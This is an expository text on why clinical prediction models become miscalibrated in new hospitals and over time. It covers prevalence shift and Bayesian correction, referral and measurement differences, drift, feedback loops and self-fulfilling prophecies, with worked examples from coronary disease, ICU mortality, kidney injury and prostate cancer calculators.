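In the testicular cancer study, benign tissue was about half as common in Indiana as in Norway. That difference would have made the Norwegian model's predicted probabilities of benign tissue too high in Indiana even if the surgeons, laboratories and tumours at the two hospitals had been identical. Hospitals also differ in how patients reach them, what staff measure and how they treat people. Some of these differences change every patient's odds by the same factor, which is easy to correct. Others affect only certain patients, so a single correction cannot remove them.

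### A different event rate

Suppose researchers build a diagnostic model at a hospital where 30% of the patients tested have the disease, and doctors then use it at a hospital where only 10% do. At both hospitals, a certain combination of age, symptoms and blood results occurs in 14% of patients with the disease and 9% of patients without it. Among 1,000 patients at the original hospital, 42 of the 300 with the disease and 63 of the 700 without it have this combination, so the model correctly displays a risk of 40% (42 out of 105). Among 1,000 patients at the new hospital, 14 of the 100 with the disease and 81 of the 900 without it have the combination. Their true risk is 14.7% (14 out of 95), but the model still displays 40%.

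This is a prevalence shift: the event rate changes, while patients with the outcome, and patients without it, look the same as before. Bayes' theorem gives the correction. In terms of odds, it states that

odds given the findings = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the event rate written as odds, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the findings are in patients with the disease than in patients without it (14/9 in the example). Under a prevalence shift the likelihood ratio is the same at both hospitals, so only the prior odds need replacing:

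correct odds = displayed odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

When the event rate falls from 30% to 10%, the prior odds fall from 3/7 to 1/9, so the multiplier for the predicted odds is 7/27, or about 0.26. A displayed risk of 40% has odds of 2/3, which become 0.173 after this adjustment, corresponding to a risk of 14.7%.

| Displayed risk | True risk at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
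| 20% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 14.7% |
| 49% | 19.9% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% |

If doctors at the new hospital treat at 20%, they wrongly treat everyone with a displayed risk between 20% and 49%. In the simulation design that Van Calster and Vickers used, with an AUROC of 0.76, the uncorrected model flags about 549 of every 1,000 patients at the new hospital, and 85 of them have the disease. The corrected model flags 123, of whom 38 have it. Of the 426 patients whom only the uncorrected model flags, 11% have the disease. Net benefit is −0.031 without the correction and +0.016 with it, so the uncorrected model is worse than treating nobody.

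The AUROC cannot detect any of this. The correction keeps patients in the same order, as the programming error that doubled the odds did, so it does not change the AUROC. The AUROC is also the same at both hospitals, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who have a predicted risk above a cut-off, and specificity is the share of patients without it who have a predicted risk at or below the cut-off. Each is calculated within one group, so changing the ratio between the groups affects neither, and the AUROC depends only on sensitivity and specificity. A validation study that reported only discrimination would find an AUROC of 0.76 at both hospitals. A calibration study would find a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.35, the natural logarithm of 7/27.

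The same formula shows how much of the miscalibration in Indiana could have come from the event rate. A drop in the event rate from 52% to 27% multiplies the odds by 0.34, which lowers a predicted 80% chance of benign tissue to 58%. But the calibration slope was 0.53, and a change in event rate alone would have left it at 1, so something else had changed as well.

### How much of the error the event rate explains

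*Prevalence Shift and ICU Mortality Miscalibration Across Institutions* tests this explanation in 185 American hospitals. Four kinds of model were trained to predict death using data from MIMIC-IV, a single-hospital American database, on 45,587 intensive care patients, of whom 10.8% died. The models were then tested on 159,224 patients in eICU, a multi-hospital database. Mortality in the 185 hospitals averaged 5.2% and ranged from 0% to 19.7%.

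The paper measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency across bands of patients grouped by predicted risk, with larger bands given more weight. This error increased with the difference between a hospital's mortality and 10.8%, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.75 depending on the kind of model. For LightGBM, one of the models, the correlation between that difference and the AUROC was −0.03. Correcting the prior odds with each hospital's own mortality rate reduced the average error from 0.071–0.085 to 0.027–0.037 for three of the models. The paper attributes about 55% to 65% of their calibration error to the event rate.

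That share is almost identical to the reduction the correction achieved, but the comparison is rough. The correction uses the actual death rate, so it also removes errors from other causes, such as better treatment, that make everyone's predicted risk too high. Chance has the opposite effect. Hospitals contributed about 860 patients on average, so even a perfect model would have had some apparent error that the correction cannot remove. Fitting a new calibration curve to 30% of each hospital's patients still left an error of 0.022 to 0.024.

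The paper's most impressive figure, a 93.5% reduction at hospitals whose mortality differed from 10.8% by more than 10 points, is less informative than it looks. No hospital had mortality above 19.7%, so all of these hospitals had mortality below 1%. Correcting for such a low rate moves nearly every prediction close to zero, where it can hardly be wrong because so few patients died.

The correction reduced the error of the fourth model, a random forest, only from 0.464 to 0.261, because its predictions were distorted in ways unrelated to the event rate.

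The correction helped less in a study of antibiotic resistance. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built models that estimate whether an infection will resist a given antibiotic before the laboratory result arrives. They trained the models on three American medical centres and tested them on a fourth, leaving out each centre in turn. Correcting the prior odds reduced the calibration error in 15 of 20 comparisons and lowered the average from 0.044 to 0.033. In the five comparisons where local resistance differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, the average fell from 0.061 to 0.037. When they resampled the patients so that 40% had resistant infections, the median error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. The correction therefore helps most when event rates differ widely, though some error remains. These are best-case results because the correction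 used the resistance rate among the test patients, whereas a real hospital would have to use last year's rate.

Sometimes the developers introduce the wrong event rate. EchoNext-Mini is a publicly released model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026), Otabor, Hassan and colleagues applied it to 45,878 patients in MIMIC-IV. Its average predicted risk of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, but only 5.1% of patients had the condition. The AUROC was 0.78.

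The model had this problem before it reached the new hospital, although the error looks like an extreme prevalence shift. When Otabor and colleagues ran the model on the test patients released with it, the average prediction was 34% and the event rate was 5.3%. The model's final layer treated every condition as if it affected half of all patients. To correct for this, they applied the usual formula, setting the old prior odds to 1 and the new prior odds to those in the released training data. In MIMIC-IV, this brought the average predicted risk of aortic stenosis to within about half a percentage point of the observed rate, without using any local outcomes.

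Developers can also make a model overestimate risk by deliberately giving a rare outcome equal weight in training, so that the common outcome does not dominate. If a model overestimates risk at a new hospital, evaluators should therefore check whether it also did so at the old one.

### The same inputs in a different clinic

The correction for prevalence shift assumes that patients with the disease look the same everywhere, but referral usually makes that untrue. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a study of ovarian tumours in 17 centres. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% at other hospitals. If only the event rate had differed, each model in the study would have had the same AUROC in both settings. But every model had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres, presumably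 because malignant tumours there were easier to tell from benign ones.

Referral can also give two patients with identical inputs different risks. Suppose 1,000 people of the same age and sex see their general practitioner (GP) with the same chest symptoms. An electrocardiogram is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 40 have heart disease, and normal in the other 900, of whom 36 have it. The GP refers everyone with an abnormal result to a hospital clinic, along with 100 of the others, of whom 4 have heart disease. The risk is 7.6% (76 in 1,000) among everyone who saw the GP and 22% (44 in 200) among those referred to the clinic.

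A model that uses only age, sex and symptoms cannot be right at both the clinic and the GP practice. If researchers build it at the clinic, its 22% prediction is correct there but almost three times too high for the GP's patients. If they build it in the practice, it underestimates risk at the clinic. A model that included the electrocardiogram would predict a risk of 40% or 4%, depending on the result, and would be correct in both settings. Leaving out a predictor does not affect calibration as long as that predictor is equally common everywhere among patients with the same inputs. It causes miscalibration when doctors use the missing predictor to decide which setting a patient goes to.

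*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) lists real cases in which the setting made a model's predictions wrong. In one, researchers developed a model for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in the community, and it underestimated risk at a tertiary hospital. In another, a model for death after a heart attack was built on clinical trial participants, who tend to be younger and have fewer other illnesses, and it underestimated risk among ordinary patients.

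Van Amsterdam argues that whether a change in case mix disturbs calibration depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. In prognosis, the predictors usually cause the outcome, as when age and diabetes contribute to a later heart attack. A diabetes clinic sees more high-risk people than a GP does, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may have the same risk in both places. If so, a model calibrated for the GP's patients stays calibrated at the clinic, but its AUROC changes because the patients there are more alike or less alike. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms used as predictors. A setting with more disease has a higher event rate, which disturbs calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

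Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models from a review. The variance of the change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models. The review also had no usable figures on calibration, so the claim that prognostic models keep their calibration remains untested in these data.

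The theory also makes the demanding assumption that the model includes every cause that differs between the settings, except those whose effects it already captures through other predictors. Framingham and the intensive care models are prognostic, and both were badly miscalibrated in new patients. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that shifts in variables outside the model can cause this. The theory gives better grounds for expecting a diagnostic model to need correction than for assuming a prognostic one will not.

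Even the relation between a predictor and the outcome can change. Two dementia models in the *Against reflexive recalibration* collection underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones in an older group than the one used to build them. The relation of high body weight and cholesterol to dementia changes with age. Correcting the average risk did not solve the problem, because the predictors' coefficients were wrong for these patients.

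### Measurements, records and definitions

A model's inputs can have the same names at two hospitals but mean different things. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which 40 clinicians examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormone therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% across clinicians, and differences between clinicians explained about a fifth of the variation in this input. A later survey showed that clinicians who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that they did not all agree on what counted as hormone therapy.

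More careful measurement can make calibration worse. Suppose researchers build a model using blood pressure readings that nurses took hastily. Random error in the readings weakens the apparent link between blood pressure and the outcome, so the model gives blood pressure a small weight. At a hospital where nurses measure carefully, blood pressure predicts the outcome more strongly than this weight reflects, so the predicted risks are too moderate. If a model is instead built on careful readings and used with hasty ones, its predicted risks are too extreme.

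Patient records also reflect how a hospital works, and a flexible model can use that information. One deep learning model, trained on 17,587 X-rays to detect hip fractures, reached an AUROC of 0.78 on new images from the same source. When researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures from similar patients, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the priority of the order and other hospital variables, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model appears to have relied heavily on which patients the staff sent to which scanner, and how urgently. These practices may be quite different at the next hospital, and a risk estimate based on them would then be wrong.

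The measurements available for intensive care patients also differ between hospitals, and the pattern of missing values itself carries information, as You, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. For example, simply having a lactate result is a warning sign at a hospital where doctors order the test only when they are worried, but not at one where every patient is tested on arrival.

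Outcomes and predictors may also be defined or recorded differently in the new population. A prostate cancer calculator built when urologists took six tissue samples underestimated risk in men who had twelve taken, perhaps because more samples find more cancers. Pathologists had also changed how they graded tumours. The calculator's data on family history came from a screening trial that asked every participant about it, whereas hospital records may mention only relatives with aggressive disease. An intensive care unit may count only deaths in the unit or all deaths before the patient leaves hospital. Sepsis is even harder to compare because hospitals can choose between several definitions.

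### Too few patients in the original study

A model can be miscalibrated for new patients even when nothing about the patients or the hospital has changed. Suppose the true event rate is 20% in every category of patient, but the researchers have only ten patients in each. By chance, four of the ten smokers with diabetes have the outcome and none of the ten non-smokers with diabetes do. A flexible model fitted to these data predicts 40% for the smokers and 0% for the non-smokers. Among new patients, 20% of each group have the outcome, so the model overestimates the smokers' risk and underestimates the non-smokers'.

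Overfitting makes predicted risks too extreme. Chance patterns in the development data push some patients' predictions up and others down, and only the real patterns reappear in new patients. The calibration slope is then below 1, which may partly explain the slope of 0.63 in the Innsbruck coronary study.

Developers can detect ordinary overfitting by testing a model on patients from the same hospital who were not used to fit it, but passing that test does not guarantee calibration elsewhere. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), researchers recalibrated a model of intensive care deaths on separate patients from its original hospital, then applied it to patients from other hospitals in eICU. The average predicted risk was nearly right, but the calibration slope was 0.72. By itself, a slope of 0.72 means that a predicted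 risk of 5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 11%, and a predicted risk of 80% to about 73%. Recalibration at the original hospital should already have corrected for overfitting, so the remaining error probably arose because the patterns that predicted death there were weaker predictors at the other hospitals.

### The same hospital ten years later

A model's calibration can worsen over time, just as it can when the model is used in a new place. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. At the end, the average predicted risk was 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the O/E ratio had fallen from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

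Predicted risk rose because patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, but mortality fell as anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. These improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. The average predicted risk was too high by a factor of almost three. A different event rate alone cannot explain this, since patients with these characteristics were now much less likely to die than the formula implied.

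Calibration drift also affected models that predicted kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. Researchers built the models on 2003 admissions with several methods, including logistic regression and neural networks, and tracked their performance to 2012. The event rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model, including those built with more advanced algorithms, increasingly overestimated risk, while the AUROC stayed near 0.75.

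### Warnings that prevent the event

A prognostic model can also become miscalibrated when doctors act on its predictions and prevent the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop in some patients. Anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will find fewer events than the model predicted and may conclude that it overestimates risk.

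Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of an event without extra treatment. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is 30% or higher, and treatment halves the risk. Only 20 patients have the event, so the O/E ratio is 0.5. If an analyst then recalibrates the model to match these outcomes, it will predict a 20% risk for the next 100 such patients. That is below the treatment threshold, so doctors will not treat them and 40 will have the event, 20 more than if the model had not been recalibrated.

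The recalibrated 20% is a correct probability, but it is the risk for patients who receive the treatment. The decision depends on the risk without treatment, which Djulbegovic and colleagues use in their threshold for prognostic models. Once doctors act on the warnings, the hospital no longer observes that risk in the patients it treats.

A model can appear to overestimate risk because clinicians acted on its predictions and prevented the outcome. To distinguish this from real overestimation, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations, because a model that helps prevent outcomes should look worse where they follow it more. They also suggest randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not, so that researchers can compare outcomes directly. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the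 time they finish.

Using models to predict kidney injury and death could impair both their own later performance and that of other models, according to a simulation with intensive care data reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). If a kidney warning changes a patient's treatment, it also changes the laboratory results that a mortality model takes as inputs.

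### Predictions that make themselves true

A model can cause the outcomes it predicts if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the hospital refuses them ECMO and they die. When developers retrain the model on these records, it predicts a 0% chance. Improvements in ECMO might have saved some of these patients, but nobody will find out because none of them receives it. Regular updating, the usual remedy for drift, makes this error worse.

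van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give an example in which the AUROC even improves. A centre wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer unnecessary radiotherapy, so it treats only those with a good chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis, but their tumours respond better to radiation.

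In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months when everyone receives radiotherapy. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive. The model predicts survival of 60% and 40%, and the centre gives radiotherapy only to patients with a prediction above 50%. Survival stays at 60% for slow-growing tumours, which are still treated, and falls to 20% for fast-growing tumours, which no longer are. If the two groups are equally large, the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because their survival rates are now further apart. Anyone who monitored only discrimination would think the model had improved, although using it had led to more deaths.

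Calibration changes in this example, since the model predicts 40% survival where 20% survive. But we cannot tell from this gap whether the patients are sicker than before or the centre is withholding a treatment that helped earlier patients. If a statistician recalibrates the prediction to 20%, the case for withholding radiotherapy looks even stronger.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions. They assume that doctors treat either everyone or no one before the model arrives, and afterwards decide whom to treat based on predicted risk. If the new decisions change the outcome in some group of patients, the event rate in that group changes, and one fixed prediction cannot match both the old rate and the new one. So if the predictions match both rates, the decisions have not changed the outcome.

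A model whose calibration stays stable can still be useful, because treatments have effects other than the predicted one. If the centre withheld radiotherapy only from patients whose survival it could not improve, the predictions would stay calibrated and those patients would avoid the side effects. The result shows only that stable calibration is not evidence of fewer deaths or events.

### One model, many sites

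These causes combine in different proportions at every site, so the size of the error varies widely. STRATIFY-AKI is an example from within a single country. It predicts the risk of hospital admission or death from acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that blood pressure drugs can contribute to. Koshiaris, Archer and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the risk of acute kidney injury in primary care*, developed the model so that GPs could weigh this harm before prescribing. They used records of 1.77 million people from English general practices and tested it on 3.81 million people from English practices that used different record software.

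Discrimination was excellent, with a C-statistic (a version of the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time) of 0.864 for one-year risk. The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio, pooled across practices, was 0.51, so the model predicted about twice as many events as occurred. With so many patients, the 95% confidence interval was narrow, from 0.49 to 0.53. But the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the ratio at another practice, ran from 0.23 to 1.15. If the error is proportional, a displayed one-year risk of 2% corresponds to about 1% at a typical practice, but could correspond to a risk from 0.5% to 2.3% at other practices.

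A lower event rate is unlikely to be the main explanation, because about 3% of people in both databases had the event within ten years. The average age was also almost the same. The frailty index, one of the 27 predictors, had a median of 0.06 in the test data and 0.03 in the original data, but its weight in the model is too small for this difference to account for a twofold error. The error may be partly due to the researchers recalibrating the five-year and ten-year predictions on the original data but not the one-year predictions. The longer-term ratios were better, at 0.69 and 0.63, but their prediction intervals were still wide.

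Koshiaris and colleagues found most of the miscalibration among people with predicted risks above 20%, and argue that it would not matter to a GP who uses a threshold of about 10% over ten years. Their argument is plausible for the ten-year predictions, since about 5% of people had a risk above 20%. It is less convincing for the one-year predictions, because 99.9% of people in the original data had a risk below 10%. So few people at higher risk can hardly account for all the miscalibration, and some of it is probably among the lower risks that GPs see every day.

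The calibration of a model that predicts deaths from Covid-19 in hospital varied even more across 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Van Calster and colleagues report a pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) of 0.65, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89, and a pooled calibration slope of 0.50. At some hospitals the predictions would be about four times too high, and at others only about half as high as they should be.

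Pooled results can conceal such differences. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) reports that one model of intensive care deaths, applied to four groups of patients, underestimated risk for the highest-risk tenth in two groups and overestimated it in the other two. Merging the four groups could produce a calibration curve close to the diagonal that was right for none of them. You et al. measured a similar effect across American hospitals with prediction sets, which list the outcomes compatible with a patient's data. Errors in opposite directions at different hospitals cancelled out, and a method that looked better on the pooled patients could do worse within individual hospitals.

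Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a good result describes one setting at one time. In their view, even tens of good validations in varied settings would not guarantee good performance at the next hospital. Taken literally, this applies to every medical test, and it does not help a hospital choose between a model with one favourable study and a model with thirty. But they still want researchers to test promising models in many places and report how much the results vary, instead of developing new models and checking each of them once. STRATIFY-AKI supports this advice, because data from 3.81 million patients gave an almost exact estimate of the average error but still left a fivefold range for an individual practice.

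Van Amsterdam warns that if a model's AUROC and calibration are both the same at a new hospital, the patients there may simply be very similar to the original ones, in which case the study has hardly tested whether the model works in a different population. For a diagnostic model, a stable AUROC with a shifted calibration curve is better evidence that the link between disease and symptoms holds in both places. The new hospital still cannot use the predicted risks until someone corrects them.

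## Diagnostic estimates for coronary disease and cancer

A doctor who suspects a disease must decide whether to scan the patient, take a biopsy, start treatment or send the patient home. The pre-test probability is the patient's estimated chance of having the disease before a test. Clinicians have long estimated this by judgement. As Andreotti and colleagues describe, they consider which diseases could explain the symptoms, then use the patient's age and other characteristics to judge which are more likely. A diagnostic model replaces part of that judgement with a calculated probability.

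The pre-test probability also affects what a test result means, because the result multiplies the odds that the doctor started with. Suppose a scan is positive in 90% of patients with a narrowed artery and 20% of patients without one. A positive result multiplies the odds by 4.5, and a negative result divides them by 8. If a patient's probability was 40%, a positive scan raises it to 75% and a negative scan lowers it to 8%. If it was 14%, the figures are 42% and 2%. When a model displays 40% for a patient whose real probability is 14%, the doctor may order a scan with little benefit, overestimate the chance of disease after a positive result, and order another test after a negative result.

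### A model that overestimated where disease was more common

The coronary model that performed poorly in Innsbruck came from *Prediction model to estimate presence of coronary artery disease* (Genders, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2012). At the 18 hospitals that supplied its data, CT angiography found obstructive disease, a narrowing of at least half the artery's width, in 31% of the patients scanned. *External validation and extension of a diagnostic model* (Edlinger, Wanitschek and colleagues, 2017) tested the model on patients referred for catheter angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a tube into the coronary arteries and injects dye. Of these patients, 44% had obstructive disease.

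The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, even though the event rate was higher there (44%) than in the development data (31%). If only the event rate had changed, the model would have underestimated the odds by a factor of 1.75, and the intercept would have been about +0.56.

The 31% mixes two very different groups, which is part of the explanation. Ten of the 18 hospitals supplied patients referred for a CT scan, and about 25% of those patients had obstructive disease. The other eight supplied patients referred for a catheter procedure, and 60% of those patients had obstructive disease. Genders and colleagues put a "setting" term in the model to distinguish the groups. Edlinger and colleagues compared their patients with the catheter group, and presumably switched the term on. A fall from 60% to 44% would by itself give an intercept of −0.65, which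 has the right sign and accounts for more than half of the error.

Differences in how chest pain was recorded probably explain much of the rest. Genders and colleagues called pain typical only if it was behind the breastbone, came on with exertion or emotion, and eased with rest or nitroglycerine. In their model, typical pain multiplied the odds of disease by 7.4 compared with non-specific pain. Staff in Innsbruck recorded only whether the patient had angina symptoms, which multiplied the odds by 1.7. Many patients with vague pain therefore seem to have received the weight meant for typical pain. This also helps to explain the slope of 0.63. Predictions in Innsbruck ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, while the observed frequency of disease ranged only from about 5% to 75%.

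The mix of patients does not explain the AUROC of 0.69 either, because Edlinger and colleagues calculated that a model with correct coefficients should have reached 0.80 in a group this varied. Refitting the coefficients to the Innsbruck data corrected the predicted risks but raised the AUROC only to 0.70, and adding four blood measurements raised it to 0.72.

The decision was whether to do the catheter procedure, which is expensive and carries a small risk of complications. A doctor who trusted the original predictions would have sent too many people with healthy arteries for it. Both this harm and the benefit of the updated model with the blood tests are calculated, not observed, since every patient in the study had the procedure. Edlinger and colleagues estimate that at a threshold of 30% the updated model could save about 10 procedures per 100 patients, after subtracting a penalty for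 missed cases. From the sensitivity and specificity they report, the model would spare about 28 people, of whom 23 have no obstructive disease and 5 do, and each missed case cancels 2.3 avoided procedures. At a threshold of 40%, the reported saving of 16 reflects 33 people rightly spared and 11 missed. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the model was fitted to the same patients.

The error can also go in the opposite direction among catheter patients. Genders, Coles and colleagues (2017), in *The External Validity of Prediction Models*, tested similar models on participants in PROMISE, a large trial of non-invasive tests for chest pain. The models underestimated disease among those who went on to catheter angiography. Doctors in the trial had usually seen a scan or stress test before ordering the catheter, but the models did not include those results. Guessing the direction of an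 error requires knowing how common the disease is, how patients reached the test, and what staff meant by each input.

### How the chest-pain tables came to overestimate

In 1979, the physicians George Diamond and James Forrester published a way to estimate the probability of coronary disease from age, sex and type of chest pain. For decades, guidelines in the United States and Europe recommended that doctors look up a patient's probability in tables based on this work. In 2011, *A clinical prediction rule for the diagnosis of coronary artery disease* updated the method's weights with data from 2,260 patients at 14 hospitals. All of them had been sent for catheter angiography, so their doctors already suspected disease strongly enough to order an invasive test.

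As CT scanners spread, doctors began to investigate people with milder or less typical symptoms, and used the tables for this much wider group. Andreotti and colleagues report that obstructive disease has become much less common over the past 30 years among patients referred for chest-pain tests, even among those of the same age.

In *Clinical pre-test probability for obstructive coronary artery disease* (2020), Feger, Ibes and colleagues measured the resulting error in 1,440 patients at 25 European hospitals. Doctors had referred about half of them for CT and half for catheter angiography.

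| Patients | 1979 model | 2011 update | Observed disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred for CT (725) | 51% | 43% | 19% |
| Referred for catheter (715) | 65% | 53% | 45% |

The 2011 update's predicted odds were only about 1.4 times too high for catheter patients, who resembled the people used to build it, but 3.3 times too high for CT patients, so no single correction would suit both groups. A separate correction for each group would not have been enough either, because the share of patients with disease varied between hospitals, from 3% to 35% among CT patients and from 23% to 77% among catheter patients.

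The tables did even worse in PROMISE. *Pretest probability for patients with suspected obstructive coronary artery disease* (Foldyna, Udelson and colleagues, 2019) covers 4,415 participants assigned to CT. The European guideline's table put their average probability of obstructive disease at 40.6%, but only 13.9% had it.

The overestimate made the table nearly useless for choosing whom to test. The guideline recommended a non-invasive test for patients with an intermediate probability, from 15% to 85%, and 97% of the participants fell in that range. When Foldyna and colleagues replaced the table's figures with the frequencies they observed for each age, sex and symptom group, half of those patients dropped below 15%. The new figures came from the same patients, so the exact share may differ elsewhere, but the error is too large for chance to explain.

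Some guidelines also recommended an invasive test when the estimate was high. British guidance from 2010 called for catheter angiography above 60%, which raised concern about angiograms that would find nothing, according to an abstract by Everett, Foley and colleagues in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* (2018). In the European data, 19% of the patients referred for CT had disease, but a quarter had a 1979 estimate of 79% or more. Applying the 60% rule to those estimates would have sent at least a quarter of the patients straight to catheter angiography.

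Genders and colleagues cite an American registry in which only 41% of patients having elective catheter angiography had obstructive disease. The tables don't fully explain this low proportion, because doctors also order tests out of caution or at a patient's request. Although the overestimation was observed, the number of unnecessary tests it caused is a calculation, because neither of the two validation studies compared clinics that used an old table with clinics that used a corrected one.

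### The current European estimate

In 2019 the European Society of Cardiology adopted a new table, recalibrated on three recent studies. Doctors could defer testing when the estimated probability of disease was below 5% and were to test when it was above 15%. For patients in between, they were to weigh risk factors and other findings, but the guideline gave them no tool for doing so. The 2024 guideline added the model described at the start, which includes risk factors, and doctors using it defer testing at 5% or below. The model's developers used data from 41,177 patients who had CT scans. Andreotti and colleagues expect doctors using it to defer testing in 27% more patients than with the earlier estimates.

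Overestimation had been the problem for forty years, but in a recent Chinese study the 2024 European model underestimated risk in patients it rated as low risk. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Risk Assessment Strategies*, applied the European rules to 17,612 patients with stable chest pain, all of whom had a CT scan. The 2024 model gave 8,159 of them (46%) a probability of 5% or less. If the model were well calibrated, no more than about 410 of these patients should have had obstructive disease. The scans found it in about 770 (9.4%).

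As a group, those 8,159 people met the guideline's standard for scanning. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 scans without a finding for each case found, and scanning this group would have produced about 10 such scans per case. At that threshold, the rule had a lower net benefit than scanning everyone, equivalent to losing about 21 true positives per 1,000 patients.

Jiang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They call the strategy safe because only 3.9% of the low-probability group died or had a heart attack during a median follow-up of almost six years, compared with 13% of the others. They add that it would defer more patients than the 2019 rule did (46% against 40%) with no more disease among those deferred. The comparison between the two rules is convincing. The evidence of safety is weaker, because these patients did have scans, and doctors could act on the results.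 Within 60 days, about 5% of the low-probability group had their heart medication increased and 0.9% had a stent or bypass operation. The study therefore can't show directly how these patients would have fared without a scan. It is probably fair to assume that most would have done as well, since few had any treatment that depended on the scan.

If patients with a 9% chance of disease do as well without a scan as with one, it makes sense to raise the testing threshold openly to about 10%. Keeping the threshold at 5% and relying on underestimated probabilities to defer more people would again depend on two errors happening to cancel.

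Other recent results are too small or too mixed to show whether the underestimation is general. In *Diagnostic performance of combined biomarkers and phonocardiography* (2026), the model put 23 of 167 patients at very low likelihood, and two of them (8.7%) had obstructive disease. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%. In *Coronary Artery Calcium Score–Weighted Clinical Likelihood Model Performance*, a version of the model that includes the coronary calcium score had an AUROC of 0.805 but overestimated disease among patients with a low likelihood.

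The PROMISE minimal-risk tool, a North American model built for the same purpose, also gave too much reassurance in Scottish patients. It is meant to identify people with chest pain who have almost nothing to gain from a scan. *Identification of patients with stable chest pain deriving minimal value* tested it on 1,764 patients in a Scottish trial. It ranked them better than the model by Genders and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.785 against 0.730, but it overestimated the chance that a patient was at minimal risk. The tool predicts the absence of disease, so a doctor who relied on its estimates would have sent home people who needed a scan.

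The 2024 model calculates probabilities only up to 45%. Above that, doctors raise the estimate by judgement when they find certain abnormalities, such as a suspicious exercise electrocardiogram, and the guideline does not say by how much. Andreotti and colleagues describe a 53-year-old man with a calculated probability of 17% and an abnormal exercise test. CT then showed a narrowing of between 50% and 69% in one artery. The abnormal test should have raised his 17%, but the guideline gives no way to tell whether the new figure was 25% or 60%. It recommends catheter angiography above 85%, and Andreotti and colleagues find it unclear how a patient would reach that figure. Validating the model doesn't validate these adjustments, and no one can draw a calibration curve for the adjusted estimates because each doctor sets them differently.

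### Two prostate calculators and the same group of men

A man with an abnormal prostate-specific antigen test or physical examination may have to decide whether to have a biopsy. A needle biopsy can cause pain, bleeding and infection, but declining one may leave a cancer undetected. Van Calster and Vickers discuss the Sunnybrook and Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial calculators, which erred in opposite directions in the same group of men, all referred for an abnormal test or examination. The group's event rate of 41% therefore cannot by itself have determined the direction of either error.

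Sunnybrook's underestimates were harmful at some thresholds below 41%, where the better default is to biopsy everyone. Suppose that men want a biopsy if their risk is at least 20%, and that a calculator places 100 of 1,000 men below that threshold, but 25 of those 100 have cancer. Using the calculator would spare 75 men an unnecessary biopsy and miss 25 cancers. At a 20% threshold, each missed cancer offsets four avoided biopsies, so the 25 misses outweigh the 75 avoided biopsies and the clinic would do better to biopsy everyone.

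The Prevention Trial calculator's overestimates were harmful at some thresholds above 41%, where the better default is to biopsy nobody. A man with a threshold of 50% considers an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. If the calculator puts 100 such men's risk over 50% but only 45 of them have cancer, the harm of 55 unnecessary biopsies outweighs the benefit of finding 45 cancers.

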